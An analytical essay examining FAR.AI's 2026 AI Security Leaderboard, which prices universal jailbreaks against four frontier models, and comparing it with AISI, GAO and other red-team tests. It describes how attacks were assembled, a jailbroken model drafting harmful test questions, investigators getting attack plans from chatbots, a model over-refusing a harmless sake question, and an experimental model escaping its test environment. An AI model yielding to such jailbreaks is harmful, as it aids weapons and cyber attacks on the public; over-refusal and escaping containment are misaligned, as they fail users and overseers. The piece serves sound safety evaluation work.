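# Is frontier AI only as safe as its least-protected model? FAR.AI's argument examined

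## What FAR.AI launched and what it argued

The AI Security Leaderboard is a public ranking of leading AI models by how well they resist people who want their help in causing mass harm. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched it on 29 July 2026 with a post titled *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for under $300.

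FAR.AI uses the ranking to argue that if someone refused by one model can go to another, then the good work at Anthropic and OpenAI protects the public less than it seems to, and everyone's safety depends on the least-protected models. That claim is hard to check, and most of it does not follow from the test results alone.

Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, founded the organisation in 2022 with Karl Berzins, its president. According to AI Frontiers' profile *Adam Gleave*, its testers examine models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for governments and public bodies including the EU AI Office. *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, a page on its website, lists public rankings as a way to encourage investment in safety. Its funding comes mostly from philanthropy. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names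 Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters, along with the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FAR.AI therefore works for at least one of the companies at the top of its leaderboard, and it has an interest in concluding that models need more outside testing. These interests are a reason to check its results against other people's tests, but hardly a reason to dismiss them.

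### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and the list changes fast. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*), and FAR.AI tested it in the week of 13 July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a rival set of safety tests from a security company, already includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, both from November. The July scores cover models that have since had successors.

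Safeguards are the technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse, filter what users send and what the model returns, monitor the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and check accounts and close those that keep setting off alarms. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give the help its safeguards are meant to block. Researchers find new jailbreaks all the time, and companies can usually fix a given one once they hear of it (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). FAR.AI cares most about what it calls universal jailbreaks, which are reusable and work on at least 75% of the harmful test requests in one domain, such as explosives.

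All four models in the headline ranking are closed, meaning they run only on servers belonging to the provider or a partner, so the provider can add a filter or withdraw the model at any time. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer has no control over those copies. Gleave said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that FAR.AI also tests open-weight models but left them off the first version of the leaderboard while it works out a fair standard for them, which is a significant omission for an argument about the weakest models.

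The harms in question are cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons. In each case, a person who wants to do harm uses a model to help. Gleave's examples are an attacker, caught by Google, who had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and members of the armed group Boko Haram who, according to researchers at Cambridge, used language models to troubleshoot explosives. Models that do damage on their own initiative are a separate problem. FAR.AI blurs the distinction a little in its launch post by mentioning an experimental model that broke out of its own test environment. That incident shows what such systems can do, but the leaderboard doesn't measure whether a model would do it unasked.

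### The argument in six steps

FAR.AI did not number its argument. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Safeguards differ greatly between models of comparable capability.
2. An attacker who meets a refusal at one model will try others.
3. The weaker-protected models are capable enough to help with serious harm, and attackers can reach them.
4. So strong safeguards at some developers protect the public little on their own.
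5. Developers can close the gap with defenses that their competitors already use.
6. So there should be a shared minimum that every frontier model meets.

FAR.AI's measurements directly address only one of these claims, that safeguards differ. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the leaderboard, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The searchers found none for the other two models, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its tools would need to spend more than $14,000 to find one, if one exists.

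FAR.AI's claim that attackers will switch between models is a reasonable guess. According to the launch post, attackers probably "will try several", and Timm and colleagues write that terrorists "could potentially shop around". Neither text gives data on how often people do this. The claim that the less-protected models are capable and accessible rests mostly on the choice of models to test, since all four were their developers' flagship products and available to paying customers.

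Timm and colleagues infer from all of this that a few good developers cannot protect everyone. They write that "all frontier models need to have a strong level of robustness" because attackers look for the weakest link.

The remaining two claims are about remedies. Every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defense, and the best safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, so FAR.AI argues that a developer with poor safeguards has chosen to have them. It proposes the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of common attacks that any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, use it to decide where to spend scarce testing money, and refer to it in international talks.

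### Two versions of the claim

The title of the launch post is a strong claim that Gleave has made before. In a 2025 letter to readers, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, Gleave wrote that "we’re only as safe as the most vulnerable model". Taken literally, this describes a weakest-link problem, in which the whole group is only as protected as its least-protected member. A dike around a low island is an example, because the sea comes in at the lowest point however high the rest is.

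The body of the post is more careful. There FAR.AI writes that overall security "greatly depends on the weakest collection of reachable, frontier models". It also describes what happens after a refusal as a race. The attacker may find a model that complies, or may first give up, settle for something less severe, or make enough noise for security staff to notice.

These are quite different claims, and a toy calculation shows how different. Suppose there are four models, two that always yield to a certain attacker and two that never do, and the attacker tries them in random order. After each refusal there is a chance *q* that the attempt ends, because the attacker loses heart or somebody notices. The attacker's overall chance of getting help is then

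½ + ½(1 − *q*)(⅔ + ⅓(1 − *q*)).

If *q* is zero, this comes to 1. The attacker always gets through eventually, and repairing one of the two weak models changes nothing because the other is still there. This is the situation the title describes. If *q* is one half, the attacker gets through about 71% of the time, and repairing one weak model reduces that to about 47%. The numbers are invented, and real attackers do not pick at random. Still, if refusals deter attackers at all, one developer's strong safeguards give everyone some protection, and each weak model that improves adds more.

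The claim that we are only as safe as the weakest model, taken literally, would also be awkward for FAR.AI itself. In May 2026 it tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards in 98 to 100% of attempts. If that model counted, bringing Grok and Gemini up to Claude's level would achieve nothing, and there would be little point in a leaderboard that pressed their makers to do it. FAR.AI can reply that DeepSeek's model is not capable enough to count as "frontier". That may be right, but the argument then depends on how much capability an attacker needs, which is a matter of degree. Gleave himself told The Cognitive Revolution that if every US developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

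There may be no single weakest model, because a model can be poorly protected in one domain and decently protected in another. FAR.AI scores each domain separately because, as Gleave explained, the people who write ransomware are mostly not the people who build bombs. An expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. The same search found none on Grok 4.5, which remained easy to break in other domains. Someone looking for help with a pathogen would therefore rank these models differently from someone looking for help with a network intrusion.

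The attacker's determination also matters. Claude and GPT withstood a fixed set of attacks, most of them adapted from public sources. AI Frontiers reports that FAR.AI's testers have at other times found universal jailbreaks in models from every frontier developer, and Gleave expects that enough effort will still produce one for any of these models. An intelligence service with skilled staff and months to work may not need the weakest model. The argument applies mainly to people who can spend $58 and search public forums but can't put in weeks of expert work.

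The softer version is the one worth testing, because it is more plausible than the title and FAR.AI's recommendations depend on it. But "greatly depends" is not quantified, so almost any finding could be made to fit. It helps to say beforehand what would count against it.

### What would count against each step

The claim that safeguards differ greatly would be doubtful if other testers, using other attacks, found the four models about equally easy to break or ranked them in the opposite order. It would also be weaker if the answers from an easily broken model were too poor to use. FAR.AI required answers to be detailed and on topic, but Gleave acknowledged that for most of the models it had no unrestricted version whose answers it could use for comparison.

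Company logs and court files could settle much of the question of whether would-be attackers switch models after a refusal. If these records showed that most stop, or keep rephrasing the same request to the same model until someone closes the account, the existence of a weaker model would matter much less. A few dramatic cases of switching would not be enough to support the claim, because it depends on how common switching is among people who could do real damage.

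An attacker who switches to a less-protected model gains little if that model is no real help. Evidence that such models add nothing to what a search engine or textbook provides, or that their makers restrict the dangerous capabilities to vetted customers, would count against the claim that they are capable enough. FAR.AI measured whether models comply with harmful requests, which does not show that a person could carry out an attack with the answers.

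The inference that strong safeguards protect little on their own is, I think, the most exposed part of the argument.

The argument fails if refusals at the well-protected companies regularly lead to an investigation before the attacker finds another way. It also fails if the best-protected models are so much more capable than the rest that forcing attackers to use the second-best makes a serious attack less likely. In either case, the gap in safeguards between developers would remain, but it would be much less alarming.

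That gap can be closed if a developer with weak safeguards can adopt the known defenses and then withstand attacks, at a cost its business can afford. If a company made a serious effort and its safeguards could still be broken for a few hundred dollars, that would be strong evidence against FAR.AI's argument. So would defenses that work only by turning away large numbers of honest users. As a small example of this problem, Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Fable 5 treated a question about how sake ferments as a biology risk and passed it to a less capable model. Developers can tolerate such mistakes in biology, but less so in cybersecurity, where harmful requests look much like the ordinary programming work that brings in their revenue.

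Finally, a shared minimum has to limit what attackers can get from models. Version 1.0 of the Minimal Standard leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. If those attacks became common and easy to carry out, a model could meet the standard and still fail to stop attackers. And if most serious misuse already involved open-weight models, a minimum that applied only to closed models would not address most of it.

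## How FAR.AI put a price on breaking each model

FAR.AI's evidence that safeguards differ greatly comes from a single experiment, which its researchers ran in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. They attacked every model with the same set of jailbreaks and converted the results into a dollar cost for breaking each one. The resulting ranking is hard to dispute, but the dollar figures are much less certain. FAR.AI gets its claim of a hundredfold gap by dividing two numbers that it calculated in different ways.

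### The attacks and the requests

Timm and colleagues started from 67 jailbreak techniques. They adapted most from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and devised a few themselves. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that most of the techniques fail on their own, but that stacking several often works. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, too many to run, so a program drew 1,000 at random. One experienced member of FAR.AI's red team (people who attack a system to test it) put together another 500 by hand, favouring techniques that tend to work.

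A random sample of 1,000 can represent 100 million combinations, just as an opinion poll can represent a whole country. If 6% of all combinations break a model, about 60 of the 1,000 will break it, however many there are in total. The expert's 500 instead measure what one skilled person can do with the same materials, so they shouldn't be read as a sample of all the combinations.

Each combination is a template that can carry any request. The researchers prepared 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical questions that give no motive but whose answers would be dangerous in anyone's hands. The technical questions took more work to write. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted them and three other open-weight models rated the drafts,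 because closed models kept refusing. Specialists from two outside firms, Nemesys Insights and Cyber Sierra, then checked that each question made technical sense and had little innocent use. The specialists agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where an industrial chemist might ask similar questions.

FAR.AI first sent every request to each model ten times without a jailbreak. None of the models gave a harmful answer to a request that stated its aim. Of the 180 technical questions, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered fifteen. So all four models refuse most of these requests when no jailbreak is used, and the experiment measures how well they resist jailbreaks.

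The test conditions differed slightly between models. FAR.AI ran Gemini and Grok at their highest reasoning setting throughout, but ran Claude and GPT at a medium setting in the first stage. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this slightly disadvantaged Claude and GPT, which still came out ahead. Gemini also had a much lower limit on answer length, but fewer than 0.1% of answers reached it.

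### Three stages and three graders

Testing all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests against four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so FAR.AI eliminated the weaker combinations in stages. It first tested each combination on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. It then tested the survivors on 24 new requests, again requiring at least 50% success. Finally, it tested the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain, where the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak meant succeeding on at least 54. FAR.AI scored each model and domain separately, so a combination could be eliminated in biology and still advance in cyber.

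The early stages rarely eliminate a good attack by chance. A combination with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer between 0 and 1. The first judged how fully the answer complied, the second judged whether it addressed the attacker's request, and the third checked it against a list of harmful details specific to that request. To count as a successful attack, an answer had to score at least 0.75 with each of the first two graders and at least 0.5 with the third. FAR.AI was this strict because developers now train models to give what OpenAI calls safe completions, which sound cooperative but leave out the dangerous part. For example, someone asking how to build explosives might get a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. Older academic tests often looked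 only for an agreeable opening sentence, so they would count that answer as a successful attack.

To check the graders, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders agreed with them on 89%. Judged by the staff's labels, the graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The jailbreak counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

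The 89% agreement rate is slightly inflated. It was 86% before staff blindly rechecked the 84 answers where people and graders had disagreed. Nobody rechecked the answers where they had agreed, so the review could only raise the figure.

The misses matter most in biology, where the graders overlooked a third of the real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the bar. The graders would probably miss fewer successes from such a jailbreak, since an attack that nearly always works is likely to produce clearer answers than a marginal one, and the same graders passed ten expert-built biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, a finding of "no universal jailbreak" deserves less confidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed only 11% of real successes.

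An OpenAI model graded the answers of OpenAI's flagship, which might raise concerns about bias. FAR.AI's staff read 100 answers from GPT-5.5 and 100 from Claude Opus 4.7, both earlier models, and after a second look they found no successful jailbreak that the graders had missed.

### What the searches found

Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations and 385 of the expert's 500 were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Neither search found any against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

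Timm and colleagues describe the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, but they are comparing total successes, and the expert had only half as many tries. The expert's choices raised the success rate from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Someone with the expert's knowledge could expect to break Grok with the first or second combination they tried, so the cost of a random search seems almost irrelevant.

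The expert mostly got further with weaknesses that the random search had already exposed. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains, the expert did best in almost exactly the same pairings as the random search (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is mildly good news for defenders, because a cheap automated search seems to be enough to show a developer where a model is weak.

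Grok and Gemini are not badly protected in every domain. The exception is biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. There is separate evidence of a real defense, which matters because the graders' high rate of misses in biology could also have produced this result. When FAR.AI sent Gemini plain biology requests, with no jailbreak, Google's systems blocked at least 97% of them before the model produced anything, but blocked none of the plain requests about explosives, cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear weapons. SpaceXAI's systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests to Grok, 39% of the chemical ones, and none about explosives or cyberattacks. Anthropic's systems blocked every request in every domain.

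All four models refused every openly malicious request when not under attack. Oddly, once a jailbreak worked, these requests were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that developers may not bother to harden models against stated malice, since an attacker can rephrase, or they may have overlooked an easy improvement. He thinks the second explanation will matter more as people use models for longer projects, because hiding one's purpose is difficult over dozens of exchanges.

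### Two ways to count the cost

The figures in the headlines, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are average costs per universal jailbreak. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. These averages imply that it spent about $3,700 to find 63 on Grok and about $5,000 to find 18 on Gemini. The same calculation for Grok in the cyber domain alone gives $24, the lowest price FAR.AI published.

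The $58 is the average price of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI's publicity suggests that it buys more than this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* described it as enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". Most of the jailbreaks that random search found worked in a single domain, and none was universal in biology. Gleave recalled that the most versatile jailbreak in the whole study covered four domains.

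An average is also a strange measure of what an attacker would pay, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak. And if most of the 63 are small variations on the same idea, the attacker is hunting for a few separate weaknesses, which are harder to hit upon than 63 would be. So Timm and colleagues worked out a second measure, the expected cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in a given domain:

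cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate

FAR.AI imagines a frugal attacker who tries combinations in random order. The attacker tests each one on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than half. A combination that passes goes through a longer test, 103 requests in all, to confirm that it is reliable. That number comes from a standard sample-size calculation. It is roughly how many trials it takes to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting a bad one and a 20% risk of rejecting a good one.

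Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, 25 of 1,000 combinations are universal jailbreaks, and one combination in ten passes the screen. The attacker will try 40 combinations on average to find one that works. Screening takes eight attempts per combination, and each one that passes takes another 95, so the average is 17.5 attempts per combination, or 700 attempts and $35 in total. If the 25 successes overlap so much that they amount to only ten distinct ones, the attacker has to try 100 combinations on average and the cost rises to $87.50. An attacker who ran all 103 attempts on every combination instead of screening first would spend $206 even without the overlap.

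FAR.AI also gives less weight to combinations that barely pass the threshold. Under its formula, a combination that scored exactly 75% counts as a little over a third of a jailbreak, while one that scored 80% counts as nearly a full one.

These are the resulting estimates for a first universal jailbreak, for an attacker who screens and for one who doesn't:

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
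|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry would be "over $14,200".

Grok's weakest domain depends on which cost is used. Cyber is its cheapest domain by average cost, at $24, but a first jailbreak there costs $206, the most of the four domains where Grok broke.

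The table suggests why. Screening cuts Grok's chemical estimate about sevenfold but its cyber estimate less than fivefold. Screening saves most when few combinations survive it, which implies that about 15% of combinations got through the cyber screen, against about 7% in chemistry. Attacks on Grok in cyber therefore succeed often, which explains the low average. Since a first jailbreak is still expensive, the successes must be very similar to each other, mostly just above the bar, or expensive to test (answers full of code may be long). The published figures don't show which. FAR.AI's claim that cyber is Grok's weakest domain relies on one of two conflicting measures.

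### Is the gap a hundredfold?

FAR.AI never managed to break Claude or GPT with its toolkit, so the cost of doing so is unknown. The $14,200 figure comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If each combination has a small chance *p* of working, the chance that *n* of them all fail is about e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, this means that fewer than 3 combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average. At 103 attempts per combination, that is about 34,000 attempts, so a total of $14,200 implies about 41 cents per attempt.

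Timm and colleagues overstate their result when they write that, if a jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much. The bound is on the average cost, and the cost of a search like this varies greatly with luck. If the average is $14,200, roughly one attacker in ten will succeed after spending $1,420 or less.

The bound also depends on how long FAR.AI kept looking. If it had run 10,000 random combinations against Claude and still found nothing, the bound would have been ten times higher, with no change to Claude. The bound is the same for every model and domain that FAR.AI failed to break, including Grok and Gemini in biology, although the price of an attempt depends on the model and the length of its answers. Timm and colleagues don't say which model's price they used.

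The "more than a hundredfold" gap comes from dividing $14,200 by $58, which gives 245. But the $58 is an average over all the jailbreaks found in any domain, while the $14,200 is the cost of a first jailbreak in one domain. If the cost of a first jailbreak is used for both, with screening, Claude and GPT are at least 69 to 139 times as expensive to break as Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as expensive as Gemini.

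Even these ratios do not compare equivalent figures, because screening sharply lowers the estimates but hardly changes the bound. When FAR.AI varied the length of the screen from no requests to 30, the typical estimate for Gemini ranged from $285 to $3,300, while the bound for Claude and GPT stayed between $13,900 and $14,200. Yet a screen should save the attacker the most money on a model that refuses nearly everything, because almost every combination drops out after eight attempts and never reaches the long test. Screening all 333 combinations with eight attempts each, at 41 cents per attempt, would cost about $1,100.

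A fair comparison has to treat screening the same way for every model. Without screening, Claude and GPT are at least 15 to 20 times as expensive to break as Grok, and at least 2 to 7 times as expensive as Gemini. With screening, using the rough figure of $1,100, they are at least 5 to 11 times as expensive as Grok and 2 to 4 times as expensive as Gemini.

All of these are minimums, so the real gap could be far larger. If no combination in the toolkit works on Claude, no amount of spending on this kind of search will break it. But on a fair comparison, the costs alone do not establish a hundredfold gap, and for Gemini in cyber they establish only about a twofold one.

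FAR.AI has better evidence for a very large gap between models than the evidence it put in the headline. The expert's combinations worked 77% of the time on Grok, 46% of the time on Gemini, and not once in 500 tries on Claude or GPT. By the rule of three, such combinations succeed less than 0.6% of the time against the two stronger models, so they work at least 128 times as often on Grok and 77 times as often on Gemini. This comparison doesn't depend on prices or assumptions about screening. It covers only the kind of attack one expert put together, but an attacker who knows what tends to work is more worrying than one who picks combinations at random.

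The ranking itself seems robust. FAR.AI recalculated the costs using different thresholds for universality, screens and degrees of certainty. Grok was the cheapest model to break every time, Gemini came next, and the costs for Claude and GPT stayed above every finite estimate.

### What the test leaves out

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because a search that adapts to each refusal is affordable for a handful of requests but not for a sweep of this size. Gleave also thinks a minimum standard should start with the basics. That is reasonable, but Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. Leaving them out therefore probably overstates the robustness of Claude and GPT the most, and so exaggerates the gap between them and the other models. Gleave thinks a determined expert could still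 break either Claude or GPT within weeks.

All 500 of the expert-guided combinations came from one person. Another expert might have done better or worse, so the test doesn't show how much of the 77% is due to Grok and how much to that person's skill. FAR.AI required the combinations to be spread evenly across different types of attack and didn't tune any of them to a particular model, so it expects a freer search to find more.

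FAR.AI's work for OpenAI and other developers could skew its results, because a company that has already seen the team's methods may have patched the weaknesses the team knows how to find. FAR.AI can answer that most of its techniques are public, so every developer has had the chance to defend against them. Results from testers who use different methods would address this concern better.

The test also covered only plain conversation. FAR.AI did not give the models tools or let them work through long tasks on their own, though many people now use them that way for programming and a serious cyberattacker probably would too.

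The dollar figures cover only model usage. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software and request sets, which took a team of specialists to build. They also leave out the cost of replacing accounts that a company closes and the risk of getting caught. FAR.AI accepts the first point and describes its figures as a way to compare models rather than as market prices.

For some attackers, though, the figures may be too high. Someone who needs the answer to one crucial question doesn't need an attack that works on 75% of a domain, or 103 trials to confirm it. Gleave conceded to The Cognitive Revolution that the field may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks for this reason. He defended the measure by arguing that finding a new jailbreak for every question is tedious enough to deter many attackers.

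### Are the answers any good?

The most serious limitation is that nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The staff who labelled the 600 answers were not specialists in weapons or hacking, and judged only whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to check. The third grader used lists of harmful details taken from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So a high score means that a model gave a detailed, relevant answer that includes many of the same details as another AI model's answer. If both models made the same mistake, the grading would not detect it.

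This would matter less if a jailbroken model answered as well as the normal one, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *The Jailbreak Tax*, a 2025 study by Kristina Nikolić and colleagues at ETH Zurich, measured how much worse a model's answers become under a jailbreak. The researchers trained models to refuse mathematics questions, which are harmless and have known answers, and then used jailbreaks to make the models answer anyway. Accuracy fell by up to 92%, according to Gleave's summary of the result for The Cognitive Revolution. With a loss that large, many of FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks would reliably produce bad advice.

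*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in 2026 by Daniel Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic, found almost no loss of capability in some of the newer closed models. Gleave thinks the most likely explanation for the disagreement is that more capable models can handle a convoluted prompt and still think clearly about the question inside it. The loss may instead vary from one model to another for reasons nobody has identified. The 92% figure was also a worst case, from models specially trained to refuse mathematics, so it was not a good guide to what a typical jailbreak does to a commercial product.

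If Gleave is right, the tax is shrinking and no developer should count on it for protection. It seems sensible to assume he is, but that doesn't tell us how good the jailbroken answers from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were in July 2026. Finding out would require comparing them with answers from versions of the same models without safeguards. The developers have such versions, and Gleave says they should run the comparison.

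FAR.AI also argues that the tax could not overturn its ranking, and this argument is strong. Poor answers from Grok would make it less dangerous than its score implies, but would not make its safeguards any better, and attackers got almost nothing from Claude and GPT that the tax could degrade. It is less clear how useful a cheap jailbreak is to the person who finds it, which the industry has begun to treat as a separate measure. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed rating each jailbreak partly by how much capability it gives the attacker.

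## Whether other tests find the same gap

Other testers, using other methods, also find that some developers protect their models much better than others, but they disagree about how much better and about whose model is least protected. The most useful check on FAR.AI's findings comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested safeguards with most of the leading companies. AISI measures the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, whereas FAR.AI estimated a cost in dollars. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, doesn't name the models it compares.

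Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave rough figures in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk that FAR.AI published. He said some of the latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours, a tenfold gap, depending on the provider. The gap between domains was larger. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

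AISI measured the gap between providers within biology. FAR.AI found no gap there in July 2026, because its attacks failed on all four models it tested. Perhaps the weaker developers had caught up in biology by then, or FAR.AI's fixed attacks were too limited to reveal differences between the four. AISI's models are anonymous, so the two tests may also have covered different companies.

The date of a model's release can matter as much as its maker. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. AISI has broken every system it has tested. It also reports that the answers it gets through jailbreaks are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, which is evidence against a large jailbreak tax.

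Davies calls these times "a pretty rough metric". They come from a handful of comparisons chosen to illustrate variation, so they can't establish the typical gap between two developers.

If the gap came from differences in capability, it would close by itself as the weaker models improved. AISI checked whether capability explained robustness by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into defenses and which models they choose to protect. The weak correlation doesn't prove that explanation, but AISI has worked with the companies on their defenses and is in a good position to judge.

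### Four refusals and four attack plans

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, got a result that seems to contradict FAR.AI's. It covertly sought help with an attack from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and got it from all four. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, dates the tests to "spring 2026". ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) dates them to April, and Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) to May.

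*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with little knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. Their prepared prompts, taken from government, nonprofit and academic sources, failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, using what GAO calls common techniques, and got a plan from each platform in under 12 of the 24 hours they had been ready to spend.

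Unlike FAR.AI, GAO also checked the answers against the real world. According to Brinsa, the investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from the electricity industry, visited suggested locations, and checked whether buying the materials would trigger a report to the authorities. They built nothing and could not verify every step. GAO calls a plan "viable" if a person could probably carry it out, which does not guarantee that the attack would succeed.

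According to Raw Story, the companies objected that GAO had no control group, so nobody knows whether a search engine would have done as well. GAO says that the information was not new, but that the platforms produced in hours a plan that would otherwise take weeks or months. The companies' criticism is fair, because without a comparison group that time saving is an estimate.

GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not reveal which was which, but the random assignment still allows a small inference. Two platforms produced bomb plans. Of the six possible pairs, only one is Gemini and Grok, so the odds are five in six that Claude or ChatGPT produced at least one of the plans. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for explosives on Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, but it tested later models than GAO did. All four companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards since the spring.

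Even so, the two results are compatible. FAR.AI used fixed attacks and counted only universal jailbreaks, while GAO's investigators needed one plan and could adapt to each reply. They ran one test per platform, and "under 12 hours" would cover both ends of the tenfold gap that Davies described, half an hour and five hours. GAO's tests therefore provide almost no evidence about the size of the gap. They do rule out reading FAR.AI's ranking as two safe models and two unsafe ones, because all four can be broken, though some take longer.

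Most of the rankings, including FAR.AI's, grade one answer at a time, so they can miss a plan that someone assembles from many acceptable answers. In its response to GAO, OpenAI counted only three of the 325 ChatGPT answers it reviewed, less than 1%, as falling short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. The conversation still produced a usable plan.

### Who is weakest now

FAR.AI promised in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* to add new models as they ship, but it seems to have announced no new results for closed models since July. All four companies it tested have released newer models, so evidence about current models has to come from other rankings.

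The clearest agreement with FAR.AI came within weeks of its launch, from F5, a company that sells security products. F5 publishes an index of how well models resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in material that a model reads. F5 Labs' *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first, with 98.01, and Grok 4.5 last, with 45.20. But on F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* in late November, Grok 4.7 High was third, with 93.31, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and several newer Claude models. Anthropic held six of the top ten places and Google held none.

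Other testers rank different models last. 0DIN's *LLM Rankings* scores models by how often exploits work on them, using exploits that researchers have already validated, and in September they worked most often on GPT-5.4. In November Gray Swan ran a public contest in which thousands of people attacked two dozen models, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break.

| Ranking (2026) | What it scores | Weakest model | A stronger model on the same test |
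|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, July | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Grok 4.5, $58 | Claude Fable 5, none found |
| F5 Labs, August | Resistance to common attacks (higher is better) | Grok 4.5, 45.20 | Claude Fable 5, 98.01 |
| 0DIN, September | Share of known exploits that work | GPT-5.4, 36% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 14% |
| Gray Swan, November | Successful breaks per attempt in a contest | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% |

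Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched another ranking on 1 December. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations, one of them adapted from *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark of safeguards against threats to national security and public safety. The score rewards a model for refusing harmful requests and, with less weight, for answering harmless ones, so that a model can't come first by refusing everything. This suits a company choosing a model, but a low score could reflect excessive caution, so the last-placed model isn't necessarily the easiest to misuse.

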